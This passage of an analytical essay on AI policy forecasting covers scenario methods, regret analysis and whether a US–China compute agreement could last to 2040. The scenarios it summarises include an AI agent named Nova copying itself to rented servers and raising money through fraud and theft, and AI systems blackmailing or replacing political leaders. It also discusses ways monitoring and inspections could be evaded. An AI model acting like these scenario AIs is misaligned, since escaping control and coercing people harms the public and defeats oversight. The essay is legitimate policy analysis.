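One partial remedy is a model that switches between states. Suppose Congress has a 2% chance of passing a major AI safety law in a "quiet" year and a 20% chance in an "alarmed" year. A quiet year has a 10% chance of being followed by an alarmed one, and an alarmed year has a 30% chance of being followed by a quiet one. In the long run, a quarter of years are alarmed (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30)), so the average chance of a law is 6.5% a year.

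If 2026 is a year of alarm, the model's probability of alarm is 70% in 2027, 31% in 2031 and about 25% in 2036. Alarm in 2026 would therefore matter a great deal for a forecast about 2027 and hardly at all for one about 2036. The model cannot predict a state that its builder left out, and four years of AI policy contain too few switches between states to estimate the switching rates well.

Another remedy is to give recent data more weight. The next table gives the average squared error of three methods for the earlier example of a regulator whose monthly incident reports jump from an average of 10 to 16. The calculations assume 20 months of data from before the jump and random variation with a standard deviation of 2.

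| Forecast based on | Stable period | First month after the jump | Fifth month after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past months | 4.2 | 40.2 | 29.2 |
| Half the weight on the latest month, a quarter on the one before, and so on | 5.3 | 41.3 | 5.5 |
| Latest month only | 8.0 | 44.0 | 8.0 |

Relying on recent data helps forecasters recover from the jump, though not foresee it. It also increases their error in stable periods, when they mistake random variation for real change. Recovery would be much slower for laws than for monthly reports, since five observations might take five years.

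Forecasters can also choose warning signs in advance and write down how they will respond to them. Anthropic's delay is an early chance to do this, because Amodei has said the company will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. For example, a forecaster might think there is a 20% chance that 2026 began a lasting slowdown, and expect an extension with 50% probability if it did and 20% if it did not. An extension would then raise her estimate to 38%, and training on schedule would lower it to 14%. If she fixes these numbers in December, she can't decide in January that she had expected whatever happened.

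## How are scenarios built, and how can policies be tested against them?

A warning sign is useful only to people who have already thought about what it might mean. Scenarios can prepare them to interpret such signs, but only for the futures that planners choose to write about.

### Choosing the drivers

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a good example. It presents five scenarios, each with two endings, based on research up to April 2025.

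The Centre for Future Generations first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI, then kept nine that seemed roughly independent of one another. For example, it dropped public backlash because that would matter mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international agreement, and it dropped job losses because they depend largely on what AI systems can do. It gave each of the nine factors only two states, yes and no.

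| Factor | Counts as "yes" if |
|---|---|
| Useful agents | AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps |
| Automated AI research | AI could make AI research at least three times as fast |
| Guardrails | Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse |
| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI systems to their developers' goals, even when people can't judge the systems' work |
| Narrow US lead | The leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one |
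| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all others |
| Powerful open models | Anyone can download a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP |
| US–China arms race | Both governments have launched big projects to outpace each other |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, make a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI |

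Allowing only two states per factor keeps the exercise manageable but hides important differences. A binding agreement between only the United States and China would count as "no", even though one of the finished scenarios depends on such a deal. Export controls aren't among the nine factors. The team treated them as something the 2024 US election would influence, then dropped the election as a factor too. Anyone studying chip controls would need to choose different factors.

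### Removing combinations

The next step is morphological analysis, listing every combination of states and removing those that are inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Nine factors with two states each give 512 combinations. The team examined pairs and triplets of states, because ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations.

It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, assuming that governments would not otherwise see AI as so urgent. It also ruled out a clear front-runner alongside a narrow US lead, unless an international agreement coordinates development. Where AI research isn't automated, the team considered alignment a less critical concern and stopped distinguishing futures by it. Finally, it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse. (The Centre's shorthand for this last rule names the opposite pair, but its explanation is clear.)

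As worded, these four rules leave 210 combinations. The team therefore did most of the choosing afterwards, when it used its own judgment to group them into about ten stories.

The rule about open models also shows how a scenario set can favour a policy before anyone tests it. The Centre acknowledges that it excluded harmless open models because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because harmless models are unlikely. An official who tested a ban on open models against such a set would nearly always find that the ban helped. The finished stories partly correct this bias, since open models do more good than harm in at least two of the ten endings.

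Larger sets of factors need a computer. Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 factors and 15,116,544 combinations. The study used a survey of experts to work out which states belonged together and produced four scenarios, which are no more reliable than the experts' forecasts. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law, had 486 combinations and mostly assessed each factor separately, which is quicker but misses interactions between factors. For example, rapid progress might be welcome if AI is easy to control and disastrous if it isn't.

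### Five futures and ten endings

The team wrote each story year by year and sent drafts to 20 outside experts, none of them from industry. The first draft of "Arms race" ended in open conflict, but some of the experts thought a long standoff was also plausible, so the final version has both endings.

| Scenario | Ending | What governance does |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI progress stalls | A bright winter | Countries cooperate voluntarily, mainly on biosecurity |
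| | Decentralised mayhem | After a wave of AI-run hacking, the US, the EU and China ban open publication of models above 10^26 FLOP |
| Big AI: a few US companies dominate | The agent economy | The US bans open release above 10^26 FLOP; the EU requires publicly funded models to be open |
| | Silicon blackmail | The US stops cloud companies from hosting large training runs for open models, even abroad; the EU enforces its laws harder and US companies suspend services there |
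| Diplomacy: an AI agent escapes control | Licensed utopia | A treaty sets up licences and inspections for advanced AI |
| | Unstable pause | The US and China restrict new releases, then loosen the restrictions as they compete |
| Arms race: the US and China militarise AI | Hot war | The US rejects a pause that it can't verify, and war follows |
| | Multipolar world | After a nuclear standoff, outside auditors watch data centres and chip plants |
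| Take-off: AI improves itself | The cognitive revolution | AI systems coordinate what is in effect a world government |
| | Loss of control | AI systems kill, replace or blackmail political leaders |

In these stories, strict rules usually follow a crisis. In "Diplomacy", an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and collects about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. Safety becomes the top diplomatic priority within weeks, but in "Licensed utopia" the treaty takes about four more years. The treaty's members review its limit on AI capabilities every year and can raise it by a supermajority, and the IAEA carries out inspections.

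Apart from one epilogue, none of the stories goes beyond 2032. Anyone interested in 2050 would have to extend them or choose drivers that matter over longer periods.

The stories also contain many government decisions, which makes it harder to test a new policy against them. The UK Government Office for Science built the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) from six uncertainties and assumed no intervention by the UK government in any of them. A British official can therefore add a policy to each scenario and ask what would change.

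### Which early signs would help?

The last step is to name early signs of each future. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't explicitly list any, but its scenarios suggest some. In "Plateau", progress flattens and investment dries up by late 2026, so the saturation of FrontierMath's hardest tier that September is evidence against this scenario. In "Big AI", the United States restricts the release of open models in early 2027. In "Arms race", satellite images show vast construction sites in China and prominent Chinese researchers stop posting on social media.

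Training compute would be a poor sign of which scenario is unfolding. The Centre assumes that the largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", but companies no longer publish enough for outsiders to tell these rates apart.

An indicator is useful only if it differs between scenarios. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face resembled the Nova incident, but AI agents also escape control in "Take-off". "Diplomacy" differs in that governments respond by holding a summit within months and agreeing to pool money for safety research. By early December 2026, the real response consisted mainly of US–China talks, a voluntary accord and some pauses by companies. Binding commitments between governments would therefore be stronger evidence than further accidents that the world is heading towards "Diplomacy".

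### Sorting futures by policy

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) sort futures by how governments respond to AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and expect superintelligence to cause human extinction unless the world changes course.

In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, then stop it, possibly for decades. In "US National Project", the US government races to build superintelligence and control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" continues the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each:

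| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and they openly favour a halt. The ratings also depend mainly on how the scenarios are described. The halt is rated as having a low risk of war, but its description assumes that countries have already agreed to it. Forcing an unwilling country to comply could be much more dangerous. Barnett and Scher doubt that "Light-Touch" can last, because they expect governments to want more control as AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If they are right, "Light-Touch" is a starting point for the other three scenarios and not a possible outcome for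 2040.

An official could test each of MIRI's policies against each of the Centre's futures. An off switch would be most valuable in "Arms race", where Washington refuses a pause because it can't check what China is doing. It would do much less in "Decentralised mayhem", where people have already downloaded the dangerous models. The comparison suggests building an off switch before developers release such models, which is more useful advice than a rating of "low" or "high".

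### What does a single detailed story test?

*AI 2027* has one very detailed main storyline. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They later added a second, more hopeful ending, but they aimed to predict accurately, not to cover a range of futures.

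Detail lets readers check whether the parts of a story fit together. In mid-2026, for example, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in the story, and a single state-backed group uses almost half of that. Readers can ask whether smuggled, older and domestic chips could supply that much, and whether the group could do everything the story requires with about 6% of the world total.

Each added detail makes a scenario less likely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole story is only 11% (0.8^10). Yet readers tend to find a more detailed story more likely. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely it was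 that the break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would both happen. The second group gave a higher probability, though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* raises the related problem that choosing the most plausible next step each time leads to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects take. Suppose a story has eight steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking nine. If the writer always chooses the more likely duration, the story will span 24 months, but the average total is about 43. The chance that all eight steps take three months is less than 2%.

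Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept part of this. They call their task impossible and describe the story as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while their median dates were somewhat later. They defend the detail by arguing that writing out the whole picture reveals questions and connections they would otherwise miss. Specific claims also let people judge years later who was right.

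That is a good defence of writing such a story, but readers may still find a vivid account more convincing than they should. They would do better to judge its claims one at a time.

Detail is also useful for testing policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The Centre's "Multipolar world" is an example of such a test. To include data centre inspections, the story has to explain what happens if someone coerces the auditors, alters the camera footage or trains a model on a small underground cluster. Some military training in the story also looks exactly like ordinary customer use, so governments end up restricting commercial AI as well. A table that recorded only whether an agreement existed would not have shown that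 side effect.

### Running a policy through many futures

Another approach is to match a policy to each scenario. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025. The workshop's five scenarios varied how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers lead the field. If AI stalls, the report suggests promoting its use and strengthening cyber defences. If uncontrollable superintelligence becomes possible, it suggests international cooperation to prevent anyone from building it. This approach helps only if officials can tell in time which scenario they are in.

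Robust decision making is a method for cases where they can't. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that it uses computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts run a proposed policy through many simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, revise it and run it again. Lempert and Popper, who developed the method at the RAND research institute from the early 1990s, call an action robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Analysts using this method derive scenarios from the policy's failures, whereas the Centre's method starts with the scenarios.

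In an invented example, a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP because legislators want to catch models with a dangerous ability that currently takes 10^27 FLOP. The law fails if the compute needed for that ability drops more than tenfold before the regulator updates the threshold. The table combines three of the annual rates of efficiency gain discussed earlier with four possible delays in updating the threshold.

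| Annual fall in compute needed | Update after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Works | Works | Works | Fails |
| 3-fold | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| 5.3-fold | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The law fails in six of the twelve futures, usually when efficiency improves quickly and the regulator is slow. If legislators revise it so that the threshold automatically falls threefold each year until the regulator acts, it works in all twelve, though only just in the worst one. But if efficiency improves only 1.8-fold a year, the threshold goes from ten times lower than needed to catch the dangerous ability to about 77 times lower after four years, and the law would cover many harmless models. Legislators would have to decide whether the protection is worth that burden, or try a smaller automatic cut.

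A real study would use thousands of futures and a model of how companies and governments respond, perhaps one of the linked models described earlier. Any one model can leave out something important, so *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends using several and involving decision-makers and the public in the analysis.

Some writers have proposed using these methods for AI. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a series for AI governance researchers, suggests simulating how technology and society interact, then looking for policies that serve several goals at once. *Rebooting AI Governance* makes a similar case. Both argue for trying these methods, but neither shows that they have improved an AI policy.

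### Measuring regret

Analysts often compare policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss any available policy would have had in that future. The next table compares a fixed compute threshold with one the regulator reviews every year. The losses are invented and combine the burden on harmless developers with the damage from dangerous models that the rule misses.

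| Future | Loss: fixed | Loss: reviewed yearly | Regret: fixed | Regret: reviewed yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods improve slowly | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Training methods improve quickly | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| They improve quickly, and tools add large gains after training | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The largest regret is 4 for the fixed threshold and 2 for the one reviewed yearly. An official who wants to minimize the largest regret would choose the yearly review, even though it does worse in the first future.

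The answer depends on the numbers in the table. If constant changes disrupted companies so much that yearly review lost 6 in the first future instead of 3, its largest regret would be 5 and the fixed threshold would look better. The answer also depends on which futures the analyst includes, because comparing the largest regrets gives a remote possibility as much influence as a likely one. Leaving out a future because it seems far-fetched already involves a rough judgment about its probability.

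### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to examine each future and the decisions leading to it. Scenario probabilities also need not add up to 100%. The Centre's ten endings leave out many possible futures, so their total would be less than 100%. GO-Science points out that its scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and that the real future will contain elements of each, so their total could be more than 100%.

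Climate researchers had a similar dispute in 2001, after the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions without saying how likely any of them was. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a danger is, and would make up their own if scientists didn't provide them. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, so scientists can't estimate their probabilities the way they would for a physical process.

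Schneider's objection is hard to avoid when money is limited. Katzke notes that most policies will probably work in some scenarios and not others, and planners then have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Katzke recommends using scenarios to find the questions worth forecasting. The Centre for Future Generations' nine factors are better suited to this than its stories. For example, adding little more than a date would turn its definition of a multilateral agreement into a forecasting question. The Centre has also called for governments to combine scenario exercises with specific, quantified projections.

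Officials may also need only a rough probability. In the regret example, let p be the chance of the first future and suppose the other two are equally likely. The fixed threshold then has an expected loss of p + 7.5(1 − p), compared with 3p + 4(1 − p) for yearly review. The fixed threshold is better only if p is above 7/11, or about 64%. Two officials who put p at 20% and 50% can therefore both choose yearly review without agreeing on p.

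### Do scenarios improve decisions?

The experimental evidence is mixed. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that scenario planning improved management students' decisions and made them less sensitive to the wording of a problem. But a classroom exercise is weak evidence of how a government will handle a policy lasting decades.

In his earlier research, Tetlock asked political experts to work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that the totals exceeded 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, and their accuracy suffered. Scenarios can therefore help people notice a danger while making them worse at judging how likely it is. Officials can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before they read the scenarios, and afterwards raising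 one only if they lower another.

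## Could an international compute agreement last until 2040?

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed long-range scenario about compute controls. In its main storyline, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". Kevin Frazier of Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, presents it as an example of scenario scrutiny, the group's method of testing proposals by writing them out as stories.

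Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave believably and cheat when they have a reason to. Readers can therefore judge whether the agreement would hold against a cheating partner, but not whether the United States would sign and comply, because the story assumes it does.

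### How does Plan A get from 2029 to 2040?

| Period | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make a deal, stop training new models for about six months and declare their chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train models again, in data centres that both governments monitor and under a shared ceiling on AI abilities |
| Mid-2030s | Development pauses once AI matches the best human experts |
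| 2040 | Governments give AI systems they trust the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers; superintelligence follows |

AI dominates the 2028 US election, and the new president proposes to China that the two countries regulate AI jointly. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie.

The two governments first take control of new chips. Only a few companies design or make them, so officials can tell these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries can check that they do. Finding existing chips is harder, but most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. Alexander reports an estimate that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. All these chips then go to licensed data centres that each side's auditors can enter.

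The missing chips could still support a very large training run. The plan's median estimate is that a secret Chinese project could start with the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s, before accounting for the chance of detection. Running at 40% of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips would perform 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. That is twice the compute of the largest training run known in July 2026.

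Plan A deals with this by letting legal compute grow quickly. It caps growth in chip production at fourfold a year. If the world's total compute grew that fast, a hidden 1.5% would shrink to about 0.0015% of the total in five years. Alexander says a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

Private companies still own the data centres and develop the models, but they have to publish nearly all their research, including code and training methods. Anyone can buy computing time in the research centres and run experiments on the latest models. The trained models stay secret. To make them hard to steal, the plan limits the data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte a second and publishes all of it. Alexander says that stealing a model over the network would take decades. At that speed, copying 630 terabytes would take about two decades, but copying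 a 10-terabyte model would take less than four months, so the protection depends partly on inspectors noticing the theft.

Publishing research helps weaker developers catch up and removes much of the reason to race, since rivals can copy any new method at once. It also helps secret projects. By the plan's rough estimate, about 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to them, compared with 14% under the strictest secrecy. The AI Futures Project accepts the leak because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and thinks outside experts would catch regulators' mistakes.

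Under the plan, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, to deter either side from leaving the deal. If the deal failed, Canada and the United States would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

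During the pause in the mid-2030s, AI systems as capable as top experts work on alignment, or keeping AI to its developers' goals, inside guarded data centres because nobody fully trusts them yet. The 2040 date is partly a storytelling choice. Alexander writes that once trustworthy systems control the most dangerous weapons, the world could wait until 2100 for superintelligence if necessary.

### What would MIRI's agreement do differently?

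MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that is stricter than Plan A. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require monitoring of runs above 10^22 FLOP. Countries would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could easily break the limit with unregistered chips in one place.

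| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continues under a rising ceiling on abilities | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Research on better algorithms | Public and regulated | Banned where it leads towards superintelligence |
| World's stock of compute | Grows fast | Under tight limits on use |
| Response to cheating | Loss of new data centres | Sanctions and, at worst, destruction of the cheater's data centres |
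| Intended length | About 11 years | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |

Under the draft agreement, countries first declare their chips and move the larger clusters to monitored sites, then add finer checks on what the chips are doing as the technology matures. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on MIRI's proposal, acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, and that some verification methods may prove infeasible.

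MIRI also admits that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets, but it considers racing to superintelligence worse.

### What are the odds of reaching 2040?

The table shows an agreement's chance of surviving from 2029 if its yearly hazard is constant. The 6.3% row is based on the plan's own analysis, which Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports as giving a roughly 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. That works out to a yearly hazard of 6.3% (1 − 0.52^(1/10)).

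| Yearly hazard | Survives to 2040 | Survives 20 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 57% | 36% | 21% |
| 6.3% | 49% | 27% | 14% |
| 10% | 31% | 12% | 4% |

Alexander's two precedents suggest a similar rate. The START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two. Two endings in 32 years is a rate of about 6% a year. But he chose agreements that had failed, which biases the rate upwards. The record of international organisations in general suggests a rate of about 0.9% a year in their first decade, though few of those organisations asked rivals to give up a technology they both wanted.

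An agreement also has to be adopted in the first place. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that he and his colleagues put the probability of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Friedman gives the range as 3% to 15%. Multiplying the lowest and highest of these figures by 49% gives a chance of about 1.5% to 10% that such an agreement begins in 2029 and still works in 2040. This range is slightly too high, because the adoption estimates aren't limited to agreements that begin in 2029.

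Success would not guarantee safety either. Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if Plan A goes ahead.

### Which features would make an agreement last?

MIRI's draft has to last longer than Plan A, so it needs a lower hazard to have the same chance of success. It would need a hazard of about 2.4% a year to have a 49% chance of lasting 30 years.

A halt at a fixed numerical limit would be easier to judge than a ceiling on abilities, which two governments that distrust each other would have to renegotiate every time they raised it. A country that left would also have less computing power ready for a race. The main weakness of a halt is that its benefits don't grow. Under Plan A, voters receive a large income from AI and Chinese companies catch up with American ones, so each year both countries have more to lose by leaving. Under a halt, businesses and armies would see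 mostly disadvantages, and a small secret project would matter more because no one else would be advancing.

The AI Futures Project considers a halt, which it calls Plan S, a serious alternative. It expects even a well-run halt to risk collapsing within a decade or so, but says people should prefer one if they think the deal would be stable and more capable AI would do little for safety research. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Compute limits could therefore outlast Plan A if a stricter agreement replaced it.

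The hazard would also vary from year to year. An agreement signed in 2029 would face US presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. Suppose the hazard is 3% in most years but 15% in the year after each election. The chance of reaching 2040 is then 0.97^9 × 0.85^2, or 55%. If Congress wrote the agreement into law and this cut the hazard in those two years to 6%, the chance would be 67%. Friedman recommends legislation that can survive a change of leadership, along with limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, outside arbitration and notice periods for withdrawal. These measures deal with the more ordinary ways in which agreements end.

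### What if the agreement breaks down?

A failed agreement could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI's economic effects, calls the extra compute that would accumulate under Plan A "dry tinder". Kokotajlo accepts that if the race resumed after some years, it might do so with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. The plan permits total compute to grow fourfold each year, a rate at which it would grow a hundredfold in less than three and a half years.

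The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, which would return both countries roughly to where they started. Friedman objects that data centres are exposed, whereas the nuclear weapons that deter a first strike are hard for an enemy to destroy. A government that feared losing its chips might strike first or seize the other side's data centres, perhaps because of a false alarm. If false alarms had a 1% chance each year of leading to destruction, they would end about 10% of such agreements by 2040. Friedman also questions whether Canada and Mongolia would agree to host data centres that could be attacked.

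Limiting compute directly would avoid most of this problem. A country can't race with chips that nobody has made, and new factories take years to build. But a limit would give up Plan A's main defence against hidden chips, which is to make hidden chips a tiny share of the total. Which risk matters more depends on whether intelligence agencies would find a secret project. If they probably would, a smaller stock of chips is safer.

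### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

Better training methods would weaken an international limit on compute, just as they weaken the thresholds in safety laws. The next table assumes that the compute needed for a given ability now falls threefold a year, and shows what happens if an agreement slows that progress. The last column shows how many chips it would take in 2040 to get the same result, in the same time, as a training run on 100,000 H100s in 2029.

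| Pace of progress in algorithms | Years until a 10^26 FLOP ability needs only 10^24 | Chips needed in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 | 1 |
| Half as fast | 8 | 240 |
| A tenth as fast | 42 | 30,000 |

Neither design could last until 2040 at the present pace, because inspectors would be looking for single chips, or for a few server cabinets at half the pace. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP has a reasonable chance of working for decades only under the assumptions in the last row, which explains why the draft bans some research as well as large training runs.

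Plan A relies on publication to remove the profit from new methods, and on regulators in each country to block the most dangerous ones. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, has agreed that it depends mainly on regulation. Judging a new training method is harder than counting chips, because a regulator who reads about the method has to decide within weeks whether it is harmless, while companies in several countries are already copying it. A method also can't be withdrawn once it has been published.

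MIRI's proposed ban on research is simpler in principle but harder to enforce, since researchers can remember an idea or work on it without a computer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario of a halt, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. But far more people do AI research than ever worked on human cloning, and much of their work looks like ordinary programming.

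### Can verification be ready in time?

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, is a little more cautious, concluding that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in every data centre and a separate centre that both sides have checked and can trust to run confidential computations.

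Suppose the hardware keeps a sealed record of each piece of work the chips do. The trusted centre could then rerun a random sample and check that the results match, without showing either government the other's secrets. If it reran 1% of the pieces, and a forbidden training run consisted of 300 of them, it would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one. A large training run would have many more than 300 pieces, so it would be very hard to hide. A small job might escape, and sampling can't detect work on chips that were never declared.

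The cost looks manageable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Other kinds of AI would be much harder to check. According to the Oxford report, detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles, because armies would have to let rivals examine the devices.

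Friedman objects to the timetable. The plan needs inspections and declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute within roughly three years, yet by its own assessment much of the essential work hasn't started or is behind schedule. The plan's six-month stop would partly address this, because checking that a data centre is only running existing models is easier than checking what kind of training it is doing. Governments could begin with a crude rule and refine it later. But a crude rule would also be more expensive for companies, and every month of delay would give them a reason to lobby for an end to it.

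As Friedman points out, better monitoring also can't give the United States or China a reason to keep accepting the rules as their relative power changes. It only reveals whether someone has broken them. He thinks Washington would reject the terms that would attract China, such as access to American research and time to catch up. thezvi agrees that finding terms acceptable to both will be difficult, but replies that many deals looked impossible until the danger became great enough.

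Kokotajlo's case for a deal is that AI differs from nuclear weapons: a country's own bombs are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its own AI systems probably would under present conditions. If leaders came to believe that, restraint would be in each country's interest even without a treaty, but neither design would last long without that belief.

### Who would hold the power?

The technology writer Ramez Naam calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism" and says it violates at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and privacy. He wants an approach to AI safety that keeps power divided among companies, citizens and governments. His objection applies more strongly to MIRI's draft, which bans some research. MIRI concedes that its agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course creates more.

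Plan A tries to limit the danger by having no single world regulator and letting ordinary customers use AI in private. Its public research also makes it harder for a company or government to train hidden loyalties into a model. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, sees an advantage in mutually assured compute destruction too. A few governments could shut down computing for everyone, but they could not keep it for themselves while denying it to people they dislike.

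Much of this dispute is about how capable AI will become. Naam considers superintelligence a made-up threat, so he sees only downsides to the controls. thezvi expects superintelligence soon, thinks that by default it would probably kill everyone, and argues that any solution will mean sacrificing something people hold sacred. Buterin is unsure who is right and suggests that both sides agree now on events that would trigger a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. thezvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

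The longer an agreement lasts, the more intrusive it must be. Going from watching 30,000 chips to watching 240 extends the access required from large data centres to universities and ordinary offices. Alexander gives this as a reason to finish within a few decades, since stopping the spread of dangerous methods entirely might need measures that look authoritarian. A longer agreement therefore faces more years of risk and probably more public resistance each year.

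### How close were the two governments in late 2026?

After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, neither of which limits compute. Axios reported that the American side called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced reports of "minimum guardrails". According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. But Trump rejected global rules on AI, and in the same week BIS tightened its chip controls by adding limits on remote access. Plan A would need the United States and China to manage the supply of chips together. At the time, the United States was still using that supply to hold China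 back, and China was threatening countermeasures.

These steps look more like the gradual approach that Friedman favours than like the start of Plan A. His list of worthwhile measures includes crisis hotlines, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, advance notices, inspections of some civilian data centres and conditional relief from export controls. The two governments have made a start on hotlines and on something close to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but they have moved in the opposite direction on export controls.

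Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would also slow China, because Chinese developers build heavily on American progress. The United States could act without negotiating first, but it would need either a law from Congress, which had not agreed on one by early December 2026, or another executive order, which the next president could revoke.

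Work on verification would be an earlier sign of an agreement than a treaty. If the equipment takes two or three years to develop and install, governments would have to be funding it by about 2027 for an agreement to begin in 2029. A joint US–Chinese test of monitoring hardware in even one data centre would be a good reason to raise the odds above the plan's own estimate of 5% to 20%. If neither government has funded such work by the end of 2027, a start in 2029 will be very unlikely, even if the next summit is friendly.
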